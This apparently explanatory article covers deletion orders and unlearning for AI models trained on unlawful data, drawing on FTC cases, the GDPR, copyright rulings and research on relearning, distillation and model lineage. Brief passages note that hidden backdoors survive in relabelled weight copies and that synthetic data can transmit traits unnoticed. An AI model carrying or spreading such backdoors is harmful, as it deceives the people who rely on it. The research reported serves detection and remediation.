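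Everalbum could keep the numerical descriptions of a user's face if that user now consented, and WW could keep a child's data if a parent did. Neither order made a similar exception for models, so the companies could not keep their models by getting consent afterward, even from most of the people whose data they had used.

The Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders both let each company keep material that the law required it to preserve, for example as evidence. Everalbum also had to tell the FTC in detail what it was keeping and why. Within 30 days after the duty to preserve the material ended, it had to confirm under oath that it had deleted it. These terms would also suit the invented agency, which may need to keep one sealed copy of its model until the claimants' cases are over.

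### A power that courts have hardly tested

None of these companies fought the order in court. Cambridge Analytica didn't respond, and Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review as part of the settlement. Judges approved the WW and Rite Aid orders after both sides had agreed to the terms. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that no court had yet ruled on the remedy and that no statute or regulation specifically addressed it. The FTC relied on broad powers to stop unlawful conduct and correct its effects.

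In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's power to recover money, holding that section 13(b), one of the agency's main enforcement provisions, did not allow it to recover a wrongdoer's past profits. If model deletion is a kind of disgorgement, a company could argue that the ruling bars deletion orders too. As Margot Kaminski explains in her Jotwell review, Wilf-Townsend thinks "disgorgement" is the wrong name and that this helps the FTC. An order to delete a model controls what the company does from now on, so it looks more like an injunction than a demand for past profits.

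The FTC had practical reasons to develop the remedy. In a letter about the Everalbum case, it said it was still asking Congress for power to fine companies for a first privacy or security offence. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, as saying that violators should give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits". Kaminski suspects that Slaughter and her fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra were building a replacement for the tools the agency was losing. The FTC later used model deletion against Ring and Edmodo in 2023 and Avast in 2024.

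These settlements are weak evidence of what a judge would order if a company contested the case. A company may agree to delete a model because the model is worth less than the legal fees, but it would be much more likely to go to court if its main product were at stake.

The FTC regulates businesses, so its orders would not apply to the invented agency. An American version of the agency would be more likely to face an injunction like the one that required DOGE's staff to delete Social Security data.

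### Unlawful data and harmful use

Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, uses the Rite Aid case to distinguish two kinds of deletion order. In earlier cases, the FTC objected to how the company had obtained its data, and the order took away something the company should never have been able to build. In Rite Aid's case, the FTC objected to what the system did to customers. Like a product recall, this second kind of order protects the public from a dangerous product whether or not the manufacturer did anything wrong.

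The two remedies require different evidence. To order deletion because the data was unlawful, a regulator has to show where the data came from, regardless of how well the model works. For a recall based on harmful use, it has to show a pattern of harm, even if every training image was lawful. A recall can also start with something milder than destruction. Manufacturers may add a warning, repair the product, stop selling it or offer refunds, and Lee thinks regulators should have a similar range of options for AI.

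If the invented agency's only problem is the phone records, more accurate scores won't make the model lawful. If the problem is that the model discriminates, the agency may be able to repair and retest it, or use it only for a task where the fault does no harm. An agency that loses on both grounds has to fix both problems, because a model retrained on lawful data could still discriminate.

Lee also argues that deletion often misses the company that did the damage. One firm may train a general model, another may adapt it, and a third may use the resulting system in its shops. Rite Aid got its face recognition technology from two vendors, and the order against it covered algorithms developed from its images. If a vendor had trained its software entirely on other pictures, the software that produced the false matches could have survived. Deletion may also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If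 a regulator orders a developer to destroy a general model because of some of its training data, a hospital that uses the model to summarise letters loses it too. Lee accepts that this could be justified if the offence was egregious or the possible harm very great, but thinks it usually would not be.

### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend objects mainly to the words "in whole or in part". He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company has to destroy a model if any fraction of the training data was unlawful. Suppose a developer trains a model on a billion photographs and obtained 1,000 of them unlawfully. Leaving out those 1,000 would probably have made no noticeable difference to the model, but under the FTC's wording the developer still has to destroy it.

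Traditional disgorgement would not go so far. It takes only the gains that the wrong caused, so a thief who invests stolen money alongside his own can keep what his own money earned. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's orders up to then were plausibly reasonable, but he is more worried about private lawsuits. A claim over a small amount of data would normally settle cheaply, but if the claimant can demand the destruction of the defendant's most valuable asset, the defendant may have to pay far more than the claim is worth.

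He proposes that courts start by asking how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, they should normally order deletion. Otherwise, deletion may still be right, depending on how blameworthy the defendant was, how much hardship each outcome would cause, and whether something less drastic would work. The alternatives include filtering the model's output and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data. A court should not prefer an alternative to deletion without evidence that it works.

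Wilf-Townsend also sees advantages in deletion. Some models can leak private information or reproduce their training images, and deleting the model stops that completely. Ordering deletion also spares a judge from having to put a price on a loss of privacy, which American courts find hard to do.

Kaminski replies that his test could bring the pricing problem back. To decide how much of a model's value came from a particular set of records, the parties would need experts to estimate its value without those records. A rich defendant could keep that argument going for years.

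The stronger reply is that the threat of losing the whole model deters companies from taking data unlawfully, because the penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose a company could buy lawful data for $1 million or take similar data unlawfully for nothing. The finished model would be worth $10 million, the data would account for 5% of that, and there is a one-in-four chance that a regulator finds out. If the company would lose only the data's share, $500,000, taking the data would cost $125,000 on average, much less than buying it. If it would lose the whole model, the average cost would rise to $2.5 million, and buying the data would be cheaper.

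This reasoning is persuasive for a company that knew it was breaking the law, but much weaker for the invented agency, which thought it was obeying the law, as the police did in the American good-faith cases. The agency's loss would also fall on taxpayers rather than on the owners of a company that took the risk.

Courts could keep most of the deterrent without treating every case alike. They could presume that a developer who knowingly used unlawful data must delete the model, and let the developer rebut this by proving that the data contributed little. The developer would then have to pay for the experts, and would lose if its records were too poor to prove this. A court could order a deployer that acted in good faith to stop using the model, and give it a fixed time to retrain on lawful data before any deletion.

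### The change of course in Washington

The FTC became less willing to use strong remedies after President Trump returned to office. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside the first such order, against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

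Some of Rytr's customers used the service to generate hundreds or even thousands of product reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this helped people deceive consumers, and Rytr agreed not to offer a service for writing reviews. Under new leadership, the FTC said in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had not described a breach of the law, because it had not alleged that anyone published a false review or that Rytr knew its customers would. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented in 2024, arguing that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

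Just over a year after making its order against Rytr final, the FTC decided that the order had no legal foundation. Rytr can start offering the service again. The order did not involve deleting a model, so its end does not establish what the FTC now thinks of that remedy, but it does illustrate a risk of deletion orders. If the order had required Rytr to destroy a model, the FTC could have restored only the company's right to build another.

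On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He said all options were still available, but a remedy had to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, point out that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require any deletion.

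On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. In 2014 Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, asked for OkCupid's data. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information, and placed no contractual limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. The FTC also accused the companies of concealing the data sharing and trying to obstruct its investigation.

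Under the settlement, the companies must not misrepresent their privacy practices. They do not have to pay anything or delete any data. Unlike companies in many earlier privacy cases, they also do not have to set up a compliance programme (Venable, *FTC OkCupid Settlement*, 2026). Under an order like Rite Aid's, OkCupid would have had to tell Clarifai to delete the photos and any models trained on them.

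Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos anyway, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data. Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" but said that the FTC should not have settled for less.

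Deletion can therefore happen without an order, when a company faces enough publicity, but it is less reliable than in Everalbum's case. Everalbum had to swear to the FTC, under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed its models, while Clarifai gave its assurance about its models to a politician's office. By the time of the deletion, Clarifai had held the photos for about 12 years. It has not said how long it used the models, and it is unknown whether anything derived from them survives elsewhere.

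The FTC could return to ordering deletion under new leadership, since only its policy has changed and no court has said that it lacks the power. State authorities and private claimants have also begun to seek deletion. An American company that trains a model on data of doubtful legality now runs less risk from the FTC than it did in 2024, but the model may still be in use when a tougher regulator takes over.

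### What European regulators can order

European data protection authorities have clearer powers under the GDPR, which lets them order an organisation to erase unlawfully processed personal data even if nobody has complained. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 reserves erasure of the whole training set or the model for cases where the unlawful part of the data cannot be erased on its own.

To judge whether a measure is proportionate, regulators may consider the risks to the people whose data the developer used, how serious the breach was, how much personal data was involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider how the developer could remedy the breach, such as by retraining the model. This is close to the balancing that Wilf-Townsend wants American courts to do, although the EDPB does not ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful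 data.

If the regulator leaves a model in place, what happens to it depends largely on whether it still contains personal data. A model can retain such data in its parameters, and someone may be able to extract it. The EDPB will treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, whether by extraction or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators should require the developer to provide evidence of this. The opinion then considers three situations.

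In one of the opinion's scenarios, the same organisation trains the model unlawfully and goes on using it, and the model still contains personal data. If a regulator orders the data deleted, the organisation can't keep using it inside the model. Otherwise the regulator has to decide case by case how far the original breach affects later use. Many companies justify using personal data by a "legitimate interest", which they have to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Unlawful training counts against the company in that assessment. A public body like the invented agency generally can't rely on legitimate interest for its official tasks, so the opinion gives it less guidance here.

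In another, a different organisation uses the model, as the housing department would with its borrowed copy of the fraud model. The department is responsible for the lawfulness of its own use, and a regulator would ask what it did to find out whether the agency had trained the model lawfully. It should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. The more risk its use creates for the people in the training data, the more thorough the check has to be. Before the ruling on the phone records, the department could perhaps say that it had no reason to doubt the statute, but it cannot plausibly claim ignorance after the ruling.

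The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law. The EDPB says a regulator may take such a declaration into account but need not accept it as proof. A buyer should therefore ask for the evidence behind it.

The last situation is the exception for anonymous models, which applies even if the user feeds new personal data into the model. A 2019-style FTC order would have the opposite result because it depends on where the model came from, while the European approach depends mostly on what the model still contains.

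The European approach protects people from having their data exposed, but it does little to stop a developer from profiting from a breach of the GDPR. Regulators can still act over the original training, and for this the EDPB refers to its full list of measures, which includes erasing the model. The EDPB does not explain when a regulator should order the erasure of a model that the GDPR would otherwise allow to keep operating. The case for erasure seems strong if the breach was deliberate, but a fine or an order to delete the records would usually be enough if the developer had relied on a statute that a court later struck down.

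National law can add to these powers. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection law. The EDPB's opinion covers only training that lacked a legal basis, not other breaches such as failing to tell people that their data was being used.

European law also largely separates the two remedies Lee describes. The GDPR covers unlawful personal data, while the AI Act lets authorities order an AI system to be withdrawn or recalled. If a regulator finds that the invented agency's model is dangerous in use, it can act under the AI Act without attributing the problem to the training data.

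### Copyright cases and the destruction of files

Unlike privacy law, American copyright law has a statute on destruction, under which a court "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of unlawful copies and of articles used to make them. If a model can reproduce a protected book, the book's author could argue that the model is such an article. Even if the judge agreed, the word "may" would allow the judge to decline to order its destruction.

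The largest settlement so far, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require the deletion of any model. Three authors sued the AI company Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading more than seven million pirated books. According to NALSAR Tech Law Forum, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training language models on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, which needs no permission. He also held that acquiring and keeping the pirated copies infringed copyright. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

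This split follows from the ruling, in which the authors won on the stored library but lost much of their argument about training, so they had little basis for demanding the models. NALSAR Tech Law Forum points out that a remedy aimed at the stored files avoids the harder question of what to do about information that a model has already absorbed. *Bartz* therefore gives some support to a developer that wants to delete its files and keep its model, but the developer can't rely on it if a court holds that the training itself was unlawful.

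When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models and training sets that contain its articles. Wilf-Townsend's *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), an early version of his argument, used this lawsuit as an example where deletion would probably be disproportionate. The newspaper's articles are a very small part of what the models learned from, and very many people use those models for purposes unrelated to news. The newspaper could answer that OpenAI chose to mix its articles with everything else, and should not be better protected from deletion because it also copied from so many other people.

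European courts have started to rule on whether a model counts as a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance rulings, and they do not necessarily conflict, because they concerned different models and laws.

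Both courts looked for much the same thing as the EDPB does when it assesses whether a model is anonymous. Under European law, a developer has a better chance of keeping a model if it can show that nothing recognisable remains in it, whether the complaint concerns personal data or copyright. Otherwise, the developer is more exposed to an order against the model itself, and deleting the original files will not fully resolve the complaint.

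## Removing unlawful data from a model and from models built on it

Suppose a regulator lets the invented agency keep its fraud model if it removes the phone records. The agency can delete the files in an afternoon, but the model will still give the same claim the same score. During training, software ran old investigations through the model, compared its scores with what investigators had found, and adjusted its parameters (the numbers that determine a score) to reduce the error. Each parameter now reflects many people's calls and tax returns. Leaving the phone fields blank for new claimants doesn't solve the problem either, because the phone records also affected how much weight the model gives to tax returns.

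*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns against treating a model like a database. It also separates two aims that people often confuse, removing the influence of certain data and stopping a model from producing certain outputs. A developer can achieve one without the other. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were holiday photos that showed the character.

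### Retraining, sharding, unlearning and filters

*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) sorts removal methods by when a developer has to act and by whether the result is certain or only probable. The table applies the same distinctions to the agency's main options and adds output filters, which don't remove any data from the model.

| Method | When to prepare | What it guarantees | How to check it |
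|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | After the ruling | The removed records had no influence on the new model | Inspect the list of training files and repeat the run |
| Retrain only the affected part | Before the first training run | The same, if the records of who used what are right | Inspect the log of which part used which record |
| Approximate unlearning | After the ruling | At best a statistical limit on the remaining influence, often nothing | Compare with a retrained model and try to bring the material back |
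| Output filter | After the ruling | Nothing about what the model learned | Try to get round the filter |

Retraining is the most reliable method, but only if the developer finds everything it has to leave out. The agency would have to look for phone data in caseworkers' notes as well as in the phone files. It would also have to check the results of its old investigations, because if an earlier version of the model used phone records to choose whom to investigate, those records still influence which cases the new model learns from.

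A fraud model is small enough to retrain cheaply, while retraining a very large language model can be prohibitively expensive. Achille and colleagues note that a retrained model can behave differently enough to disrupt the systems around it. At the agency's threshold of 80, for example, a retrained fraud model might flag twice as many claims, so the agency would have to test the threshold again.

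Sharding reduces the retraining needed to remove unlawful data. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, or shards, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their answers. If a court later rules that one record was used unlawfully, the developer deletes it and retrains only the sub-model that used it.

How much retraining sharding saves depends on where the unlawful records are. If k unlawful records are spread at random across S shards, the chance that a particular shard contains none of them is (1−1/S)^k, so the expected number of sub-models to retrain is S(1−(1−1/S)^k). With 20 shards and 50 unlawful records, that is about 18.5, so sharding saves little. With five unlawful records, it is about 4.5. If all 50 records came from one source and the developer had kept that source in a single shard, only one sub-model would need retraining.

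Keeping each source in its own shard can make the model worse. A sub-model trained on only one kind of data may fit that data too closely, and combining several such sub-models can produce poor results. Smaller shards also mean weaker sub-models. Achille and colleagues report that, on seven image-recognition tasks, sharding methods could reduce the computation needed to remove a record to 0.3% of that needed for full retraining, but with more errors.

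If every old case contained both phone and tax data, all 20 sub-models learned from phone records, however the agency divided the cases. With one sub-model for phone data and another for tax data, the agency could have dropped the phone sub-model at once, but it would never have had a model that could detect when a claimant's calls and tax address disagreed.

Some developers add noise during training to limit the influence of each record, a technique called differential privacy. It can guarantee that any small part of the data had at most a negligible effect on the model. It wouldn't help the agency, because the phone records were a large part of its data.

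Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model. In a common version, the developer trains the model further so that it performs worse on the material to be removed, while also training it on other material to preserve its general ability. This takes much less computation than retraining, but most methods for generative models provide no proof that the material has been removed.

An output filter blocks certain answers without changing the model. It can stop a chatbot from printing someone's phone number, although the operator may have to keep the number to recognise it. A filter would not serve the agency's purpose, because it could hide any mention of phone calls in the explanation of a score but could not remove their effect on the score.

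### Whether unlearned material comes back

An unlearned model may fail to answer a question because the information is gone, or because further training has suppressed the answer. One way to tell which is to train the model a little more on harmless data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They first made it unlearn ten of these authors until it stopped giving their names.

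The researchers then gave the unlearned model one of two kinds of extra training. The first used other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second used questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions. The second kind restored more of the forgotten names with every unlearning method tested. After 50 steps of one common method, questions about the same authors restored nothing, while questions about other authors restored forgotten names after a few updates. Those names appeared nowhere in the new questions, so the model must have kept them. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it made the names much less likely to return.

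Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a model's outputs can wrongly suggest that it has lost a capability. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model in both languages. A regulator testing only the outputs would have concluded that the Korean was gone. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A similar experiment with multiplication and division had the same result.

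They also found a remedy, which was to train a new network, starting from random parameters, on the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learned the permitted skills and, in most tests, relearned the forbidden ones far more slowly than the unlearned model did. In a version that needs less computation, they partly scrambled the old parameters and then repaired them in the same way. At its strongest setting, this version came close to resisting relearning as well as a model retrained on clean data, with 60–80% as much computation. The saving is modest, but the developer needs to label only a tiny fraction of the original training data, which helps when nobody knows where all the unwanted material is.

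Some newer methods resist relearning better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model that unlearned facts on five topics. After 1,000 steps of training it again on two of them, it correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. In a related test, a rival method designed to prevent relearning reached 58% accuracy. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resisted relearning better than its competitors, but not as well as retraining.

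A regulator judging an unlearned model should therefore ask how quickly it relearns the removed material compared with a model that never saw it, as well as which questions it no longer answers. The comparison is needed because any model can learn the material if trained on it. For a large language model, the developer may only be able to run this test on a smaller version. The agency could retrain its fraud model without the unlawful data, so a regulator would have little reason to accept unlearning instead.

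### What passes to fine-tuned copies

If the housing department fine-tuned its borrowed copy of the model by training it further on its own tenancy cases, that training started with all the agency's parameters and usually would have changed them only slightly. Removing the unlawful data's influence from the agency's model does not change the department's copy.

A regulator may have to establish that one model was built from another when nobody kept a log. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 family trees of language models and tried to work out which model was the parent of which. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, and its descendants partly inherit this tendency. Their main method picked the right parent 74% of the time using the actual training examples, and 56% of the time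 using similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing would have been right about one time in six for most of the trees.

Both figures are too low to prove by themselves that one model was built on another, and the researchers already knew which model each tree started from and which tasks were involved. When they could compare the parameters directly, a simple measure of distance identified every pair of parent and child models, but not which of the two was the parent. A court that can order both sides to hand over their parameters should do so before it relies on tests of outputs.

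The result gives regulators another reason to seal unlawful records before destroying them, because the records are the best available means of finding models derived from them. If the agency destroys every phone record in the first week, it may later be unable to tell which models in other departments were derived from its own.

### Distilled models and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The student may have a different structure and none of the teacher's parameters, so anything it inherits must come through the teacher's outputs.

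Researchers disagree about how much training data passes from a model to models built on it. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found 1,955 passages that a large teacher model could reproduce word for word but an ordinary small model could not. A student the size of the small model, trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word, reproduced only 18 of them. A student trained on text written by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages.

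*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that student models could reproduce 11.35% of the samples their teacher had memorised, even though the teacher's and students' training sets shared no records. The researchers also tested whether someone could tell from a student alone which records the teacher had used. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best attacks scored between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on how they had distilled the student.

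The percentages are not directly comparable. Borkar and colleagues counted only passages that the small model had failed to memorise by itself, which are harder to pass on. Their student had also trained on the same passages as the teacher. Zhang and colleagues' design is closer to the legal problem, where a company that never held the unlawful records distils a model trained on them. However, the models in that study were older and smaller, and had trained on only a few thousand examples. It seems fair to conclude that distillation loses most of what a teacher memorised, but that a developer can't assume it loses everything.

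It is easier to prove that one model was distilled from another than to prove what the distillation passed on. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared recurring grammatical patterns in models' answers. They tested 12 public models descended from students of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had trained most of the 12 further without using R1. From text alone, the researchers picked R1 from a list of candidates in all 12 cases, and they did not wrongly attribute the two original models that had not been distilled from it. The test works only if the true teacher is on the list, and failing to find a match does not rule out distillation. A match also does not show whether any unlawful record survived in the student.

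Synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by a model, can carry influence that no reader would notice. In experiments described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes began to favour cats too. The effect may depend on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing power. It is still a good reason not to declare a synthetic dataset clean just because a search finds no names or phone numbers.

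A developer can try to make synthetic examples as different as possible from the originals and train a new model only on those. When Achille and colleagues tried this with pictures of flowers, the new model classified 52% correctly, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures. Better generators have probably narrowed that gap since 2023, but the examples still have to resemble the originals enough to be useful, which limits how different they can be.

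### Embeddings and released weights

Many systems also store embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from records so that similar records get similar lists. An embedding of a phone record is another form of that record, and the agency should delete the two together. A tax return is lawful data, but the model that computed its embedding may have learned from phone records which differences between taxpayers matter. If so, the agency would have to recompute the embedding with a model that wasn't trained on phone records. The new embeddings won't match the old ones, so it would also have to rebuild any search tool or model that uses them. Without a log of which model computed which embedding, it may have to redo them all.

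A developer that has published a model's weights (the file of parameters) can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. An investigator can find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so the investigator then has to compare the parameters themselves. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), relabelling such a copy doesn't change what it inherited, which can include memorised training data and hidden backdoors.

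Removal also needs to cover the files that developers save during training. These often include the optimiser's state, a set of running figures that influences the next adjustment to the parameters. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that this state can carry a source's influence even when the model's outputs show no sign of it, and that later training without the source can make that influence appear in the outputs. An order that covers only the finished model would let a developer resume training from a saved file and recover some of what the order was meant to remove.

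### A presumption of taint

After several generations of models, an author may have no realistic way to prove that any part of a model derives from her book. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose solving this problem by adapting the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine from American criminal cases.

The proposed rule would apply only after a court had held that training an earlier model infringed copyright and was not fair use. The author whose copyright was infringed would then have to show that a later model was "principally derived" from the earlier one. She could do this by showing that the later model started from the earlier one's weights, that its developer distilled or merged it from the earlier model, or that much of its training data came from the earlier model's outputs. A company that fine-tuned a lawful model on its own documents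 would not be affected.

Once she had shown this, the court would presume that the later model was tainted unless its developer proved otherwise. The developer could produce records of an independent and lawful training history, or prove that it had removed the taint by rebuilding the model or by reliable unlearning. If the developer failed, the court would choose from graduated remedies. It could order the affected component to be switched off, or ban the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. It could also order royalties or a share of the profits. It would order destruction only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement.

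The proposal sensibly puts the burden on the party that has the records. American patent law already does something similar. If a patent holder shows that a product was probably made by its patented process but can't find out for certain, the manufacturer may have to prove that it used a different process.

The comparison with patents also shows the proposal's main weakness. Selling a product made by a patented process can itself infringe the patent, so the presumption helps to prove something the law already forbids. Copyright law has no general rule against selling a product whose making involved infringement. Courts usually ask whether the product itself copies protected expression, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. They call their proposal a rule of evidence, but under it a model could be unlawful to sell "even when no side-by-side similarity can be marshaled". That looks like a new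 kind of liability, and a legislature should decide whether to create it.

The analogy with criminal procedure has limits too. When a court excludes tainted evidence, this affects only the trial. If officers seize heroin unlawfully, prosecutors may be unable to use it as evidence, but the police don't have to return it. Mukherjee and Chang would restrict the model itself, often when the company that holds it did nothing wrong. They would let courts soften the remedy for innocent developers, but they don't offer a good-faith exception like the one for police evidence.

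A developer who took no part in the first lawsuit could also fairly ask to argue fair use again. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the earlier judgment binds only the original developer and those closely connected with it. If an unrelated company built the later model, much of the promised saving in court time would disappear.

Yoon and colleagues' results should make courts reluctant to accept unlearning as proof that the taint has gone, so most developers would have to rebuild the model or show that its history is clean. The research on distillation gives developers a better argument, because a student model may reproduce very little of what its teacher memorised.

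A narrower version would avoid most of these objections. A regulator that already has power over models derived from unlawful data could presume that a model is derived from such data if its owner has no records of its origin and other evidence suggests that it is. If the housing department can't explain where its fraud model came from, and the model's parameters closely resemble those of the agency's model, the department should have to prove that it built the model independently.

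### Whether later deletion can cure unlawful training

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that removing unlawful data from a model after training does not make the training lawful, however well the removal works. They assume the best case for the developer, in which the cleaned model's outputs are statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the data. Their main reason is that infringement is complete when the copying happens, just as a thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence but has still committed theft.

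A model's weights may be a copy of the works it was trained on if someone could recover those works with the right tools. Even where copyright law allows the training, it could be unlawful as a breach of contract or unfair competition. A developer that deletes the data after launch still keeps the money it saved on licences and its lead over competitors.

Deletion does not erase liability for what has already happened. People whose phone records the agency obtained unlawfully may have a claim even if it retrains the model. But that doesn't by itself make the retrained model unlawful to use. An order to stop using a model concerns future use rather than compensation for past harm, so whether retraining has really fixed the problem can matter a great deal to such an order. The EDPB also treats past liability and future use separately.

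The argument that the weights may still contain a copy is strongest against unlearning. Lee and colleagues showed that a model with the right outputs can still hold what it was supposed to lose, so identical outputs don't prove that the copy is gone. The argument doesn't apply to a model retrained from scratch on clean data, because that model contains nothing from the removed works.

The argument also depends on the contested premise that training on copyrighted work without permission infringes copyright. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite *Bartz v. Anthropic* in support, but the plaintiffs in that case won on the pirated library, not on training itself. Bogen and colleagues noted that American courts had so far rejected claims that generative models are themselves derivative works.

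Utsunomiya and colleagues themselves recommend a cure. They want developers to save copies of the model often, so that developers can return to the last version saved before an unlawful source was added and retrain from there on clean data. This would produce a lawful model after the event, which suggests that they object to imperfect cures more than to late ones.

How much work a developer saves by retraining from an earlier saved version of the model depends on the order of the training data. If the developer shuffles 50 unlawful records at random into a single pass through the data, the first will appear, on average, about 2% of the way through (one part in 51), and the developer would have to repeat about 98% of the training. If the developer had left the legally doubtful source until the final tenth of training, it would have to repeat only that tenth.

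Neither retraining nor reverting to an earlier version removes a commercial lead. Suppose a company would have needed a year to license its data, but took it unlawfully and launched at once. If it rebuilds the model on licensed data a year later, it still has the customers it gained in the meantime. A temporary ban of the kind Mukherjee and Chang propose would deal with that advantage better than destroying the rebuilt model. The invented agency has no competitors, so adding a ban to retraining would achieve very little in its case.

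## Planning for reversal before deployment

Before its model scored anyone, the hypothetical agency could have prepared for losing the phone records. Much of its later trouble came from missing information, such as when a tax return had arrived or which departments had a copy of the model. Staff can record these details in seconds at the time, but may be unable to recover them five years later.

### A register of legal dependencies

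The agency should begin by listing every legal basis the system depends on, who is challenging it, and what else would become invalid if it were struck down. Each entry should name a particular provision, because courts strike down sections and regulations. If an entry just read "public task", staff would not know which scores to seal.

| Legal basis | What needs it | Known challenge | What falls without it |
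|---|---|---|---|
| Section on obtaining phone records | Collection, training and scores | A privacy group's lawsuit | Every model version that learned from them, and its scores |
| Section on obtaining tax records | Training, scores and caseworkers' checks | None | The model, and many independent grounds |
| Regulation on automated risk selection | Running the model | None here, but a foreign court has struck down a similar rule | The choice of whom to investigate |
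| Caseworkers' delegated power to stop benefits | Every decision | None | Every decision, including the correct ones |
| Agreement to lend the model | The housing department's copy | None | The department's scores |

The first warning that a legal basis may fail often comes from a case about another law. The EU Court of Justice struck down the directive behind Ireland's phone-records Act eight years before it ruled on the Act itself. The register should therefore include rulings on similar laws elsewhere. One named person should review it every month, estimate the chance that each legal basis will be struck down, and tell managers when that chance rises.

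The agency is least likely to lose the tax-records section, which nobody is challenging, but that loss may also do the most damage. Without the section, the agency would lose its model and its best reason for keeping many past decisions. Caseworkers could reduce this risk by finding a second source, such as a tenancy agreement, before they stop a large payment.

Dutch public bodies already publish something similar. In June 2026 the national Algorithm Register had 513 member organisations and 1,450 descriptions of algorithms. *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2024), the interior ministry's guide to completing an entry, has fields for the legal basis, the data and the supplier, although no law required organisations to fill them in. The legal-basis field covers the process in which officials use the algorithm, so a reader might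 not learn from it that the algorithm was trained on data collected under a different law. An agency that borrowed the form would need to add a field for the legal basis of the training data and another for any pending challenge.

### A record for every decision

The register identifies the laws that matter, but the agency also needs to connect them to the people affected. For each decision, it should record:

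- the exact version of the model and the datasets behind it
- the claimant's data that the model used, with its source and date
- the score and the threshold at the time
- what the score contributed, in the caseworker's own words
- any independent ground, with when and why the agency obtained it
- everyone who received the score

How much the score contributed to a decision is the hardest of these to record accurately. A caseworker who has seen a score of 93 may sincerely believe she would have stopped the payment without it. The agency can hide the score until she has written a provisional decision, and mix in some randomly chosen claims so that she can't assume every claim on her desk scored highly. Investigation results from the random claims are also useful for training later models, because no earlier model influenced them.

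### What the EU AI Act requires

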